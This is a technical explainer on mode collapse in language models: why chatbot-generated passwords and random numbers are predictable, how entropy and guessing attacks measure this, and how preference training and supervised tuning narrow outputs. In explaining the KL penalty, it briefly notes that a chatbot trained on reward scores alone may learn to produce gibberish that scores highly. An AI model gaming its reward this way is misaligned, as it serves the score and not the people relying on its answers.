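# Predictable outputs from language models in security tasks: mode collapse, random choice and generated passwords

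## What mode collapse is, and when it matters for security

A language model has mode collapse when it concentrates its probability on one or a few outputs even though many others would be equally acceptable. A request for a joke, a baby's name or a number between 1 and 100 has many good answers, but a chatbot with mode collapse gives most people the same two or three. The name comes from statistics, where the mode is the most common value. Usually mode collapse just makes the answers boring, but it becomes a security problem when someone uses the answer as a secret, such as a password, an encryption key or a PIN, because anyone else can ask the same model for the same thing and learn what it tends to answer.

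How serious the problem is depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse. Cryptographers and password researchers had distinguished most of them before chatbots existed.

### One token at a time

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short chunks such as words, parts of words or single characters. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. Ordinary software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of each token's probability given the text before it. If each of the sixteen tokens in a particular password has a 90 per cent chance of following the ones before it, the model will produce that exact password in nearly one request in five.

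Some providers let users see the logarithms of these probabilities (log-probabilities), so outsiders can examine the distribution behind a draw. Irregular, a security firm with a commercial interest in such findings, did this in *Vibe Password Generation*, which it had published by February 2026. When it asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for a password, lowercase v had a 46 per cent probability of being the first character. A uniform choice among 70 characters would give each about 1.4 per cent. The character drawn that time was a capital V.

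Even if the sampling is fair, a language model's output is easy to guess when one answer has half the probability.

Temperature is a setting on the draw. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability at temperature T is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature (T) of 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. A lower value sharpens them and a higher value flattens them. For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, these become about 99 and 1 at T = 0.5, and 75 and 25 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 100 per cent. No positive temperature changes the ranking of the tokens, and one high enough to even out the good answers also makes nonsensical tokens more likely. Commercial providers also tend to cap the temperature. When Irregular ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ten times at 1.0, the maximum for that model, one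 password still appeared twice.

To build a chatbot, developers first train a model only to predict text, using an enormous collection of writing. The result is a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. After the line "Can anyone suggest a good password?", it may well produce more forum posts. Developers then train the model further on example answers, on people's preferences between pairs of answers, or on rewards for answers that pass some check, such as whether code runs. This produces a tuned model, also called instruction-tuned or aligned, which behaves as an assistant. Both kinds of model draw tokens in the same way, but tuning changes the probabilities and often concentrates them on fewer tokens.

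### Other reasons for a repeated answer

A model can repeat itself without having collapsed, because people's own choices are lopsided and a model that has learned from their text ought to reproduce that. In 2009 a hacker stole some 32 million passwords from the games company RockYou. Bonneau (2012), in *Guessing human-chosen secrets*, a talk on his doctoral work at Cambridge, lists the most common, including 123456, which occurs 290,729 times, and "password", which occurs 59,462 times. A base model that offers 123456 far more often than any other string therefore reflects people's choices accurately. To show that tuning has collapsed a model, one has to show that its answers are narrower than they were before, and the natural check is to give the base and tuned versions the same prompt and compare their answers.

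Temperature zero makes any model repeat itself. Suppose a model puts 50.1 per cent on heads and 49.9 per cent on tails. Nobody would call that collapsed, yet at temperature zero it gives heads every time. So it proves little that ten runs of Claude Opus 4.6 at zero gave Irregular the same password ten times. It is much more telling that this password also kept coming back at ordinary settings. (Even at zero the output of commercial models can vary a little, because, as Irregular notes, providers typically add some randomness.)

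A model can also reproduce a whole string from its training text if the string appeared often enough or in a prominent enough place. This seems to have happened when Irregular asked Google's image generator, Nano Banana Pro, for a picture of a sticky note with a secure password on it. The note tended to show a password from a famous xkcd comic about password strength, which any decent cracking list already contains. The string that a collapsed model produces most often, however, may be one that nobody ever wrote. It looks strong, and no cracking list will contain it until someone thinks to query the model.

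An attacker can exploit a repeated password whichever of these causes it, but the fix depends on the cause. Changing the temperature won't remove a memorised string from the model, and cleaning the training data won't make the output random if the temperature is zero.

### Varied, even, and hard to guess

Diversity, uniformity and unpredictability are different properties, though people confuse them. Diversity means that a model's answers to the same prompt differ. Uniformity means that all the options are equally likely. Unpredictability means that an informed attacker cannot guess the answer, and it is the only one of the three that protects a secret.

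A secret needs to be hard to guess, and varied, evenly distributed outputs can still be easy to guess. A counter that issues 000001, 000002, 000003 and so on uses every six-digit number once before repeating any, but it is useless for security because anyone who has seen one value knows the next. A biased coin can produce a good secret even though its outputs are uneven. If it lands heads 60 per cent of the time and is tossed a thousand times, even the most likely sequence, all heads, has a probability of about 1 in 2^737, which is far too low for an attacker to guess it.

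Language models can produce outputs that are varied but predictable, like a counter's. Fifty generated passwords may include almost no duplicates and still start with the same characters and follow the same pattern of letters, digits and symbols. They would pass a test that only counts distinct answers, but an attacker who has noticed the pattern has far fewer possibilities to try.

### Entropy and the best guess

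Putting numbers on this takes a little notation. Let p_1 be the probability of the most likely secret a generator can produce, p_2 that of the next most likely, and so on down to p_N. Shannon entropy is the average surprise of an output, in bits:

H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i

Min-entropy looks only at the top of the list:

H_min = −log2 p_1

Guessability is the share of secrets that an attacker finds within a given number of guesses, b, if the attacker knows the probabilities and starts with the likeliest:

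λ(b) = p_1 + p_2 + … + p_b

For a uniform choice among N strings, both entropies equal log2 N. When the choice is uneven, min-entropy is the lower of the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it in its glossary entry *Min-entropy* as a common worst-case measure of unpredictability. NIST's standard on sources of randomness, *Recommendation for the Entropy Sources Used for Random Bit Generation* (Turan, Barker and colleagues, 2018), uses min-entropy throughout and calls it "very conservative". The standard ties it to the attacker's chance of guessing correctly on the first try, since with H_min bits, no single value has a probability above 2^−H_min.

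A generator's Shannon entropy can be far higher than its min-entropy. For example, a generator might give one fixed password half the time and otherwise draw uniformly from 2^100 other strings. The fixed password contributes ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits to the Shannon entropy. The other strings each have a probability of 2^−101 and together contribute ½ × 101 = 50.5 bits, for a total of 51 bits. The min-entropy is only −log2 ½, or 1 bit. An attacker who knows the generator has a 50% chance of guessing a password on the first try, and another billion guesses would barely improve that chance.

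The average number of guesses is no better a guide. Here it is about 2^98, because the truly random half of the passwords take so many guesses that they dominate the average, even though the other half are guessed at once. Massey (1994), in *Guessing and Entropy*, proved that Shannon entropy sets a lower limit on this average: if the entropy H is at least 2 bits, the best possible guesser needs at least ¼ × 2^H + 1 guesses on average. He also proved that there is no useful limit in the other direction, since the average can be arbitrarily large while the entropy is arbitrarily small. If the generator above chose its random branch only once in a million times, its Shannon entropy would drop to about a ten-thousandth of a bit. The average number of guesses would still be around 6 × 10^23, although almost every user would have a password that is guessed at once.

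Min-entropy is useful because attackers rarely need one particular account. Turan and colleagues consider an attacker who faces many secrets from the same source and can use any of them. The attacker tries the k likeliest values against one secret and, if none works, moves on to the next. With k = 1, the expected number of guesses per success is 1/p_1. They prove that no other choice of k can bring it below 1/(2p_1) + ½. Min-entropy therefore equals the base-2 logarithm of the expected number of guesses in the best attack of this kind, or exceeds it by at most one bit. Against the half-fixed generator, the attacker needs an average of two guesses per captured account.

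Min-entropy has a limitation too, because it depends only on the probability of the most likely output. A generator that produces one fixed password half the time has a min-entropy of 1 bit, whether the rest of its passwords come from 2^100 strings or from three. Guessability captures the difference because it can be measured at any number of guesses a real attacker could make. Bonneau's *The Science of Guessing* (2012) applies the same idea, replacing Shannon entropy with partial guessing metrics. One of them measures the work needed to break a chosen share of accounts. With the 2^100-string version of the generator, an attacker can break half of the accounts with one guess each, but to break 60 per cent must be prepared to make more than 10^29 guesses per account.

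Bonneau also had a practical reason, which is that nobody can estimate Shannon entropy for human passwords from a sample of realistic size. *The science of password guessing* (2012), his post on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that over half of the nearly 70 million Yahoo users in his data had a password that occurred only once. Most of his guessing metrics still seemed to be rising as he added the last million passwords. The frequencies of common passwords are easier to estimate than those of rare ones, and this is also true of passwords generated by language models. Fifty requests are enough to reveal a password that a model produces a third of the time, but they reveal very little about strings it produces once in a million.

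### What the attacker knows

Turan and colleagues define entropy relative to what an observer knows before seeing the output, so a string has no entropy of its own. A sixteen-character password has about 98 bits of entropy for someone who believes it was drawn uniformly at random, but it may have very few for someone who knows which model wrote it. Password-strength meters score only the characters, not how they were generated, so they assign about 100 bits to a password that a chatbot produces repeatedly.

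Security analysis takes the view of the better-informed observer. This principle dates from nineteenth-century military ciphers, which were meant to stay secure even if the enemy knew everything about the system except the key. Bonneau likewise assumes that the attacker knows the distribution completely. For human passwords, this somewhat overstates the knowledge of an attacker who has to rely on old leaks. The assumption is closer to the truth for a language model, at least for its most common outputs, because the attacker can buy access to the same model and sample it thousands of times. Kelsey, McKay and Turan (2015), in *Predictive Models for Min-Entropy Estimation*, proposed a similar approach to testing random sources, using programs that try to predict each output from the previous ones.

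An attacker may not know the exact prompt, model version or temperature behind a given password, but this uncertainty gives only limited protection. If a thousand combinations of model, wording and settings are equally plausible, and each has its own most likely password, the uncertainty adds at most log2 1000, or about 10 bits, to the min-entropy of the most predictable combination. In practice, some combinations are more plausible than others, because people tend to ask for passwords in much the same words.

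A cryptographic random generator remains unpredictable even to someone who knows its full design. Turan and colleagues describe three parts: a source of random bits, an algorithm that accumulates those bits and supplies them to programs, and a sound way of joining the two. The source may be dedicated hardware, such as a noisy diode, or system data such as timings and mouse movements. An optional conditioning step evens out bias, which is why the bent coin would be good raw material. Health tests check that the source is still working. A deterministic algorithm can then stretch the input into a long stream that nobody without the internal state can feasibly predict. If the source fails, no other component can make up for the missing entropy. The ideal output has as many bits of entropy as it has bits, and in a 2023 report NIST justifies a tolerance of at most 2^−32 of a bit per bit. The operating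 system on any ordinary computer includes a generator of this general kind. A password program uses it to choose each character with equal probability, so reading the program's code doesn't help an attacker predict the password.

### Guessing online and offline

The number of guesses an attacker gets depends on where the guessing happens. In an online attack, the attacker enters guesses on the real login page, so the service can count them. Services that follow NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* must disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failures on one account. NIST illustrates this limit with six-digit codes. If the code is truly random, 100 guesses succeed in one attack out of 10,000. The odds are that low only if the 100 most likely values have little combined probability. With the half-fixed generator, the first guess succeeds half the time. The limit also does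 little against an attacker who makes one guess per account across thousands of accounts, a strategy whose success rate min-entropy measures.

In an offline attack, the attacker has stolen the service's password database and guesses on private hardware, where the service can't limit the number of guesses. A careful service stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and infeasible to reverse. The service also mixes in a random value, the salt, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. The attacker hashes guesses and looks for a match. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* puts attackers' capacity at "many billions of hashes per second". At ten billion a second, an attacker can try 2^40 possibilities in under two minutes, while 2^100 would take about four trillion years.

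Services can slow this down with a deliberately slow hash, as NIST requires. If each guess takes a million times as long, 2^40 guesses take about three and a half years. This helps protect a mediocre password, but it gives almost no protection to one among the first thousand on the attacker's list, which still falls in a tenth of a second. Claims that attackers could crack a chatbot's password in seconds therefore depend on assumptions about the hash. Irregular says its own estimates assume a simple hash and no limit on attempts.

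The usual safeguards do not catch such passwords either. NIST considers entropy too hard to estimate for passwords that people choose, and relies mainly on length, requiring at least 15 characters where the password is the only check. A 16-character password that a chatbot produces often meets this minimum. NIST also requires services to reject anything on a blocklist of common, expected or compromised passwords. The passwords that popular models produce most often would belong on such a list, but someone has to query the models to find them and then add them.

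Predictable passwords would be a small worry if only the occasional careless person asked a chatbot for one. In *LLMs Generate Predictable Passwords*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) was not surprised that models generate passwords badly. He was concerned that AI agents acting on their own will create accounts, and so will need passwords that no person has chosen or perhaps even looked at.

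## Why preference training narrows a model's outputs

Developers tune a chatbot to improve its answers, but it isn't obvious why this should also make them less varied. A model could be just as helpful while giving a different good joke or password each time.

One explanation is a bias in the human ratings used for preference training. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a second network whose scores predict which answer a person would prefer, and then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score well. In *Verbalized Sampling* (2025, accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning), Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that when two answers are equally good, raters tend to choose the more conventional one, because people like text that is familiar and easy to read. They call this typicality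 bias and draw on older findings in psychology, for instance that people come to like things they have seen before and judge easily processed statements to be truer.

### How a slight bias sharpens the distribution

Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole answer y, and q(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learned reward has the form

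r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

where u(y) is the answer's true quality and α is the strength of the raters' bias. (They also allow for a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, which makes no difference to the result.) The base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity, since a model trained to predict an enormous amount of text gives conventional text a high probability.

Training then aims to maximise

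J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) )

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the tuned model and the base model, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities move apart. The number β controls how heavily this divergence is penalized. Developers include the penalty because reward models are imperfect, and a chatbot trained on the scores alone may learn to write gibberish that scores highly.

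This problem has an exact solution. Define

q*(y) = p(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Using this to replace r(y) in J gives

J(q) = β log Z − β Σ q(y) log( q(y) / q*(y) )

The remaining sum is again a KL divergence, this time between q and q*. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the best possible tuned model. Now put the biased reward into q*. Since exp( α log p(y) / β ) is the same thing as p(y) raised to the power α/β, the result is

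q*(y) ∝ p(y)^γ exp( u(y) / β ), with γ = 1 + α/β

The exponential factor is the same for answers of equal quality, so it cancels out. The tuned model therefore produces each of these answers with probability proportional to its base probability raised to the power γ, and γ is above 1 if the raters have any typicality bias.

Suppose four strings are equally good and the base model gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If γ is 3, their cubes are 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which add up to 0.1, so the tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The top string was four times as likely as the bottom one and is now 64 times as likely. Shannon entropy falls from about 1.85 bits to 1.28, and min-entropy falls by about half, from 1.32 bits to 0.64.

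A power of 3 requires α to be just twice β, so even a slight bias is enough if the penalty for drifting is half as large. The bias only has to break ties, and raters don't have to choose a worse answer over a better one. When a prompt has thousands of equally good answers, every choice between them is a tie.

Many developers now skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). This doesn't avoid the problem. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that DPO fits a model of the same form as q*, with the reward left implicit.

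### Why a higher temperature doesn't undo it

Raising the probabilities of whole answers to the power γ is equivalent to sampling whole answers at a temperature of 1/γ. Turning the temperature up to γ would therefore undo the change if a model drew each answer in one go, but models draw one token at a time, and temperature acts on each draw separately.

Suppose the first of the four strings begins with K and the other three with M, so that the tuned model starts with K 64 per cent of the time. At a temperature of 3, the probability of K falls only to 55 per cent, and the four strings have probabilities of about 0.55, 0.23, 0.15 and 0.08, instead of the original 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The three M strings regain their original proportions to one another, but as a group they are still too rare, because the draw of the first character depends on M's total probability, regardless of how many strings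 begin with M.

Even a temperature that worked on whole answers would make bad answers more likely than they are under q*. Applying it to q* gives p(y) exp( u(y) / (α + β) ), which returns the good answers to their base proportions but weakens the quality term by dividing u(y) by α + β instead of β.

Sometimes the gap between options' scores is too wide for a higher temperature to make much difference. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines prompts that ask a model to choose evenly among options. More than 94 per cent of calls produced the same option, and on some prompts the leading option's score was over 14 units ahead, which makes it more than a million times as likely as its rival. A temperature of 2 would still leave odds of about 1,100 to 1. If the base model had preferred the option by only two to one, typicality bias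 would have to raise that ratio to a power of about 20 to open such a gap. A small enough β could produce that power, but needing one so large is also a reason to look for other causes.

### How strong is the raters' bias?

Zhang and colleagues tested for typicality bias in HelpSteer, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the answer with the higher base-model probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. These estimates mean that an answer one standard deviation more typical had 42 to 47 per cent higher odds of being rated more helpful. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness, the estimates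 fell to 0.46 and 0.49.

The regression is decent evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that they do so among *equally good* answers, because two correct answers can still differ in quality. If one is clearer and also more probable, a sensible preference for clarity would look like a bias towards probable text.

The derivation also gives a bonus for the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the regression measures the average log-probability per token. If raters respond to the average, the power for answers of L tokens is 1 + α/(βL). With α at 0.57 and β assumed to be 0.1, the derivation's formula gives a power of 6.7, while the corrected version gives about 1.36 for a 16-token answer and 1.02 for a 300-token one. The HelpSteer estimates support the direction of the effect but don't establish its size in a deployed chatbot.

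The paper also uses five base models to compare the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers in 2,500 pairs sampled from each of four other datasets. The preferred answer was the more probable one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. These datasets mostly lack separate correctness ratings, so the comparison can't show whether raters preferred familiar text or good answers that also happened to be probable. One of the four, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements rather than people's. This makes it weaker evidence about human psychology, but it may matter more in practice because developers increasingly use models as judges. If those judges also prefer probable text, replacing human raters with them won't remove the bias.

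### Narrowing without biased raters

Some researchers locate the trouble in the objective, whoever does the rating. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same solution, q*, and compare any two answers a and b:

q*(a) / q*(b) = [ p(a) / p(b) ] × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Small differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. At a β of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues give as an example of a low value, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an answer's probability relative to a rival's by about 22,000. If a reward model with no typicality bias scored the third of the four strings 0.01 higher than the others through ordinary error, the tuned model would give that string more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

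Random error in the reward can promote any output, including a string that the base model rarely produced, whereas typicality bias amplifies what the base model already favoured. Researchers could test for this difference by comparing a tuned model with its base model. If the base model did not particularly favour the tuned model's favourite output, typicality bias would be a poor explanation.

When the rewards are equal, as they often are when a program checks the answer, the exponential factor is 1 and the formula keeps the base model's proportions, so the four strings stay at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. GX-Chen and colleagues still count this case as a source of collapse, because base models usually favor some correct answers over others, and lowering β doesn't make the rarer ones more likely relative to the common ones. That is fair if the aim is an even spread, but the unevenness comes from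 the base model, and tuning only fails to correct it.

In the version published in 2026, GX-Chen and colleagues say that the objective causes collapse whichever algorithm optimises it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty *prevents* mode collapse, using the same formula, in which q* gives some probability to every answer that the base model could produce. Both results are correct because they use different standards for what counts as collapse. Only the stricter standard is useful for secrets, since a model can leave every string possible and still give the same password nearly every time.

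*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the first half of the objective, maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty only as a counteracting force. Without the penalty, a model earns the highest average reward by putting all its probability on the top-scoring answer, even if that answer scores only slightly higher than the others. If several answers tie exactly for the top score, a model that uses all of them earns the same average reward as a model that uses only one.

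Chance during training can then determine which correct answer a model favours. According to *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026), training on pass-or-fail rewards creates a feedback loop. The model produces a batch of answers, and the update reinforces the correct ones. An answer with a small early lead appears more often, so it gets more reinforcement and becomes more frequent still. Rare answers drop out because training can't reinforce what the model doesn't produce. In a batch of sixteen, an answer with a probability of 1 per cent fails to appear 85 per cent of the time.

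### Learning from a narrow set of examples

Raters and rewards can't fully explain the narrowing, because much of it happens before either is involved. Developers usually begin with supervised tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested one family of models, poems lost more variety at this stage than in the preference training that followed.

A model's outputs may narrow simply because its training examples come from a few sources with similar habits, which it picks up by imitating them well. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, examined two tuned versions of Olmo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model whose makers publish its training data and intermediate stages. One version learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other models. Averaged over 15 tasks, supervised tuning removed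 62 per cent of the base model's diversity of meaning, and DPO removed only another 4 per cent. The other version, which learned from a broader mix of sources, lost 38 per cent in supervised tuning and a further 23 per cent in DPO.

The same method therefore reduced diversity by very different amounts depending on the data, and preference training removed more diversity when more remained. The comparison isn't a clean experiment, because the second version's supervised tuning started from the first version after its own supervised tuning. Part of the difference therefore reflects the effect of retraining an already narrowed model. Still, the sequence shows that supervised tuning can restore some diversity as well as remove it. Karouzos and colleagues also found that Olmo models trained with rewards directly from the base model kept about 93 per cent of its diversity. The reward objective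 may be designed to collapse, as GX-Chen and colleagues put it, but in this case it had caused little collapse.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), by contrast, cites research by Liu in which supervised tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. It also describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who investigated why chatbots' stories so often feature a lighthouse and a man called Elias, and traced the pattern in one open model to 3,053 stories in its tuning data. A password that a model often generates could similarly come from a few thousand tuning examples that all contain much the same "strong" string. Nobody outside the company can check this for a commercial model, because the data is secret.

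### From prose to passwords

Random strings seem like the ideal case for the typicality account. One sixteen-character string drawn from letters, digits and symbols is about as good a password as any other, so a vast number of answers are nearly equal in true quality, and the slightest bias can determine the choice among them.

Typicality bias can only magnify differences already present in the base model's probabilities. If the base model gave every string the same probability, raising those probabilities to any power would leave them equal.

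Even mild sharpening can make a long string much more likely. Suppose that at each of sixteen positions the base model gives one favourite character a probability of 30 per cent and divides the rest equally among 69 others, independently of earlier choices. The string of all sixteen favourites then appears about once in 230 million requests. Raising the probabilities to the power of 3 and rescaling them gives each favourite character a probability of 99.7 per cent, and the string appears in 96 per cent of requests. Even with the milder power of 1.36, it appears in about one request in 5,000. At that rate, a login page that allows 100 guesses would not stay safe for long against an attacker who could try many accounts.

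The claim that this happens to real passwords is an inference. Raters rarely compare two passwords, and the experiments by Zhang and colleagues cover tasks such as poems, jokes, dialogue and random numbers, but not credentials. A reward model that has learned to favor probable text in general might also favor probable strings of symbols. It might equally score such strings more or less arbitrarily, in which case the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues would be the better guide. People's ideas about randomness could also contribute. Irregular noticed that none of the fifty passwords it collected from Claude Opus 4.6 repeated a character, and suggested that repeats may look less random. Raters might share that impression, but so might the people who wrote the example passwords in the base model's training text.

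Irregular gives a much simpler explanation, which doesn't mention raters. It says that language models are built to predict the next token, which it calls "the opposite" of sampling characters securely and uniformly. On this view, prediction alone is enough to make the passwords weak, and neither better prompts nor a higher temperature can help.

A model trained to predict its data can, in principle, produce random outputs. The best prediction for a fair coin is 50 per cent heads, so a model that has learned to predict fair coin tosses perfectly will produce fair coin tosses when sampled. Likewise, a perfect predictor of uniformly random passwords would generate uniformly random passwords. Skobelev and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They measure how often two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, and show that the rate for a model differs from the rate for the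 data it is trained to match by at most the square root of the KL divergence between the model and the data. As prediction improves, the model's diversity must approach that of the data.

They also tested this by giving four small tuned models further supervised training on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four models repeated themselves a median of 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey respondents did. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human rate. Training a model to predict can therefore widen its range of answers if the examples are varied. However, a survey question has only a handful of possible answers, far fewer than the number of possible passwords.

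Because of that difference, much of Irregular's practical point still holds. A model could learn to predict uniformly random passwords almost perfectly but give the same fixed string once in every 10,000 requests. Its KL divergence from the ideal would be about 0.0001, an error so small that training would do little to correct it. Yet its min-entropy would be only about 13 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random sixteen-character password, which would make it useless for generating passwords.

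The data that real base models learn from is also far from uniform. It includes passwords that people chose and ones they made up as examples for manuals and tutorials, and any of the mechanisms above could magnify its unevenness. Irregular tested only tuned commercial models, whose makers have not released the base versions, so its results fit all of these explanations.

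## Base and tuned versions of the same model compared

Many developers of open models release both the base and tuned versions, so researchers can compare them directly. Random numbers make a convenient test because the right distribution is known, with every number in the range equally likely.

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked 18 small open models, each with at most 8 billion parameters, for a random integer from 1 to 5, 1 to 10, 1 to 20, 1 to 30 and 1 to 100. Seventeen of the models have a public base version, but two of those hardly ever replied with only a number when tuned, which left 15 usable pairs.

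### Reading the distribution instead of sampling it

Earlier studies estimated a model's distribution by asking the same question over and over, often about 100 times per setting, and counting the answers. That is too few to see much detail. Even a perfect generator would leave about 37 of the numbers from 1 to 100 unused in 100 draws. Ansari instead calculated the probability of each answer from the model's token probabilities:

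P(n) = Σ_v P(v | prompt) × P(stop | prompt, v)

Here v is a way of writing the number n, either with or without a space in front. The calculation includes both because models treat them as different tokens. P(v | prompt) is the product of the token probabilities, and the last factor is the probability that the model stops there. Without that factor, the probability of the answer 1 would include every answer that begins with 1. If a model starts 30 per cent of its answers with the digit 1 but stops there in only a tenth of those, the answer 1 has a probability of 3 per cent.

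Dividing each P(n) by the total for all valid numbers gives the distribution among valid answers, P'(n). The measure of unevenness is the total variation distance from uniform:

D = ½ Σ |P'(n) − 1/N|

This is the share of probability that would have to move to other numbers to make the distribution even. A perfect generator scores 0, and a model that always gives the same number from 1 to 30 scores 0.967.

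The method has no sampling error for the spellings it covers, and it separates the model's effect from that of the software that draws the tokens. That software often discards the least likely tokens before each draw (a setting called top-p), which could itself narrow the output. At a typical setting, top-p added a median of only 0.035 to the distance. As a check, Ansari drew 5,000 answers from one small tuned model. The calculated probability of the model's most likely number, 15, was 57.9 per cent, and 15 made up 58.7 per cent of the valid answers.

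### Old favourites and new ones

In all 15 pairs, the tuned version's choices were less uniform than the base version's. The table shows six of the pairs for the range 1 to 30, where a uniform choice would pick each number 3.3 per cent of the time.

| Model | Base version's top answer | Tuned version's top answer | Distance from uniform, base | Distance from uniform, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
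| Gemma 3 4B (Google) | 5 (6.0%) | 17 (over 99.9%) | 0.135 | 0.966 |
| Gemma 3 1B (Google) | 30 (6.5%) | 15 (99.7%) | 0.178 | 0.964 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (Alibaba) | 17 (17.8%) | 15 (99.3%) | 0.445 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3 8B (Alibaba) | 17 (19.9%) | 17 (95.7%) | 0.475 | 0.924 |
| OLMo 2 7B (Ai2) | 19 (4.5%) | 17 (19.0%) | 0.063 | 0.520 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B (Hugging Face) | 17 (5.7%) | 17 (7.0%) | 0.145 | 0.260 |

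For the two shortest ranges, tuning mostly strengthened a favourite that the base models already had. From 1 to 5, the top answer was 3 in 30 of 33 tests of tuned models and in 13 of 16 tests of base models. From 1 to 10, it was 7 in 28 of the 33 and 11 of the 16. The typicality account predicts this pattern, since raising the base probabilities to a power widens the leading answer's lead. The 33 tests are not independent, because they cover only 17 tuned models, most of them tested with two versions of the prompt.

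Sharpening alone can't explain the results for the longer ranges. Raising probabilities to a power doesn't change their order, so the base model's most common answer should stay the most common after tuning. When the range was 1 to 30, it did so in only three of the 15 pairs. The base version of Gemma 3 4B gave 5 about twice as often as 17, and sharpening would have widened that gap, but the tuned version gave 17 almost every time. The base version of Qwen3 1.7B gave 17 most often, but the tuned version gave it less than once in a thousand answers.

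Something in the tuning must have favoured particular answers, though perhaps only slightly. Under the formula from GX-Chen and colleagues, Gemma's switch from 5 to 17 requires the reward for 17 to exceed the reward for 5 by at least 8.5 times β, which is only 0.0085 if β is 0.001. Supervised examples that happened to contain 17 could also have caused the switch.

Ansari writes that tuning "installs" one habit of avoidance and "sharpens" another. Ansari denies that it installs a favourite number shared across models, since the probability of 17 rose after tuning in ten pairs and fell in five.

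Base models already tended to avoid the ends of the range, giving 1 and 30 only about a third as often as the average number in between. This tendency was much stronger in tuned models, where the median ratio was below 1 in 10,000. Raising the base probabilities to a power of about 8 would be enough to produce a ratio that low.

The habit that tuning adds is avoiding round numbers. Base models gave multiples of 10 roughly their fair share, but for the range 1 to 100 the median tuned model gave them almost none. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because mode collapse alone could produce the same result. If each tuned model always repeated one randomly chosen number, about nine in ten models would never give any number from a particular set of nine. The median share for that set would then be zero, even if tuning had nothing to do with roundness. Ansari removes each model's top answer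 to allow for this problem when measuring the preference for odd numbers, but not when measuring the avoidance of round ones. Many of the tuned models gave more than one number, so some of the avoidance is probably real. The reversals in individual models are still better evidence that tuning does more than sharpen existing preferences.

The reversals come with a caveat, because the base and tuned versions got different prompts. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so they got two worked examples, with 4 and 9 as the answers, and continued the pattern. The tuned models got a chat request, with "Answer:" already in place for this comparison. No tuned model got the base models' prompt, so some of the difference may come from the chat format. Karouzos and colleagues cite Yun and colleagues (2025), who found that chat templates themselves reduce diversity. Whether the tuning or the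 format is responsible hardly matters to chatbot users, who get both together. It matters more for explaining the reversals, since a new prompt could easily change the ranking in a nearly flat distribution like OLMo 2's. The prompt is a less likely explanation for Qwen3 1.7B, whose base version gave 17 more than five times as often as uniform random choice would.

### Larger models and an informed opponent

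West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had already found by sampling that base models were closer to uniform than tuned ones. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions, one from Meta and three from the Tulu project. Of the Tulu versions, one had supervised tuning, one had DPO, and one had the full recipe, which combines both with reinforcement learning.

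Each model was asked for a random integer from 0 to 10 until it had given 1,500 valid answers. The tuned versions' chi-squared statistics, which measure distance from a uniform distribution, were at least about ten times as high as the base version's. Meta's tuned version gave 7 most of the time. The base version also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin. The 70-billion-parameter models did worse than the smaller ones, with or without tuning.

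West and Potts also raised the temperature for the smaller tuned models until their next-token entropy was at least as high as the base model's. The numbers these models generated were still less evenly distributed than the base model's, apparently because the extra randomness mostly made invalid answers more likely.

Tuned models looked much better when they had to list ten numbers at once. At the larger size, three of the four spread their numbers more evenly than the base model did, but they achieved this by avoiding repeats. A truly random list of ten numbers from 0 to 10 has no repeats only about once in 650 tries, yet this was the commonest result for every tuned model. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a real random generator does. If a list never repeats a number, anyone who has seen the first nine has only two candidates left for the tenth. (Irregular's Claude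 passwords also lacked repeats.)

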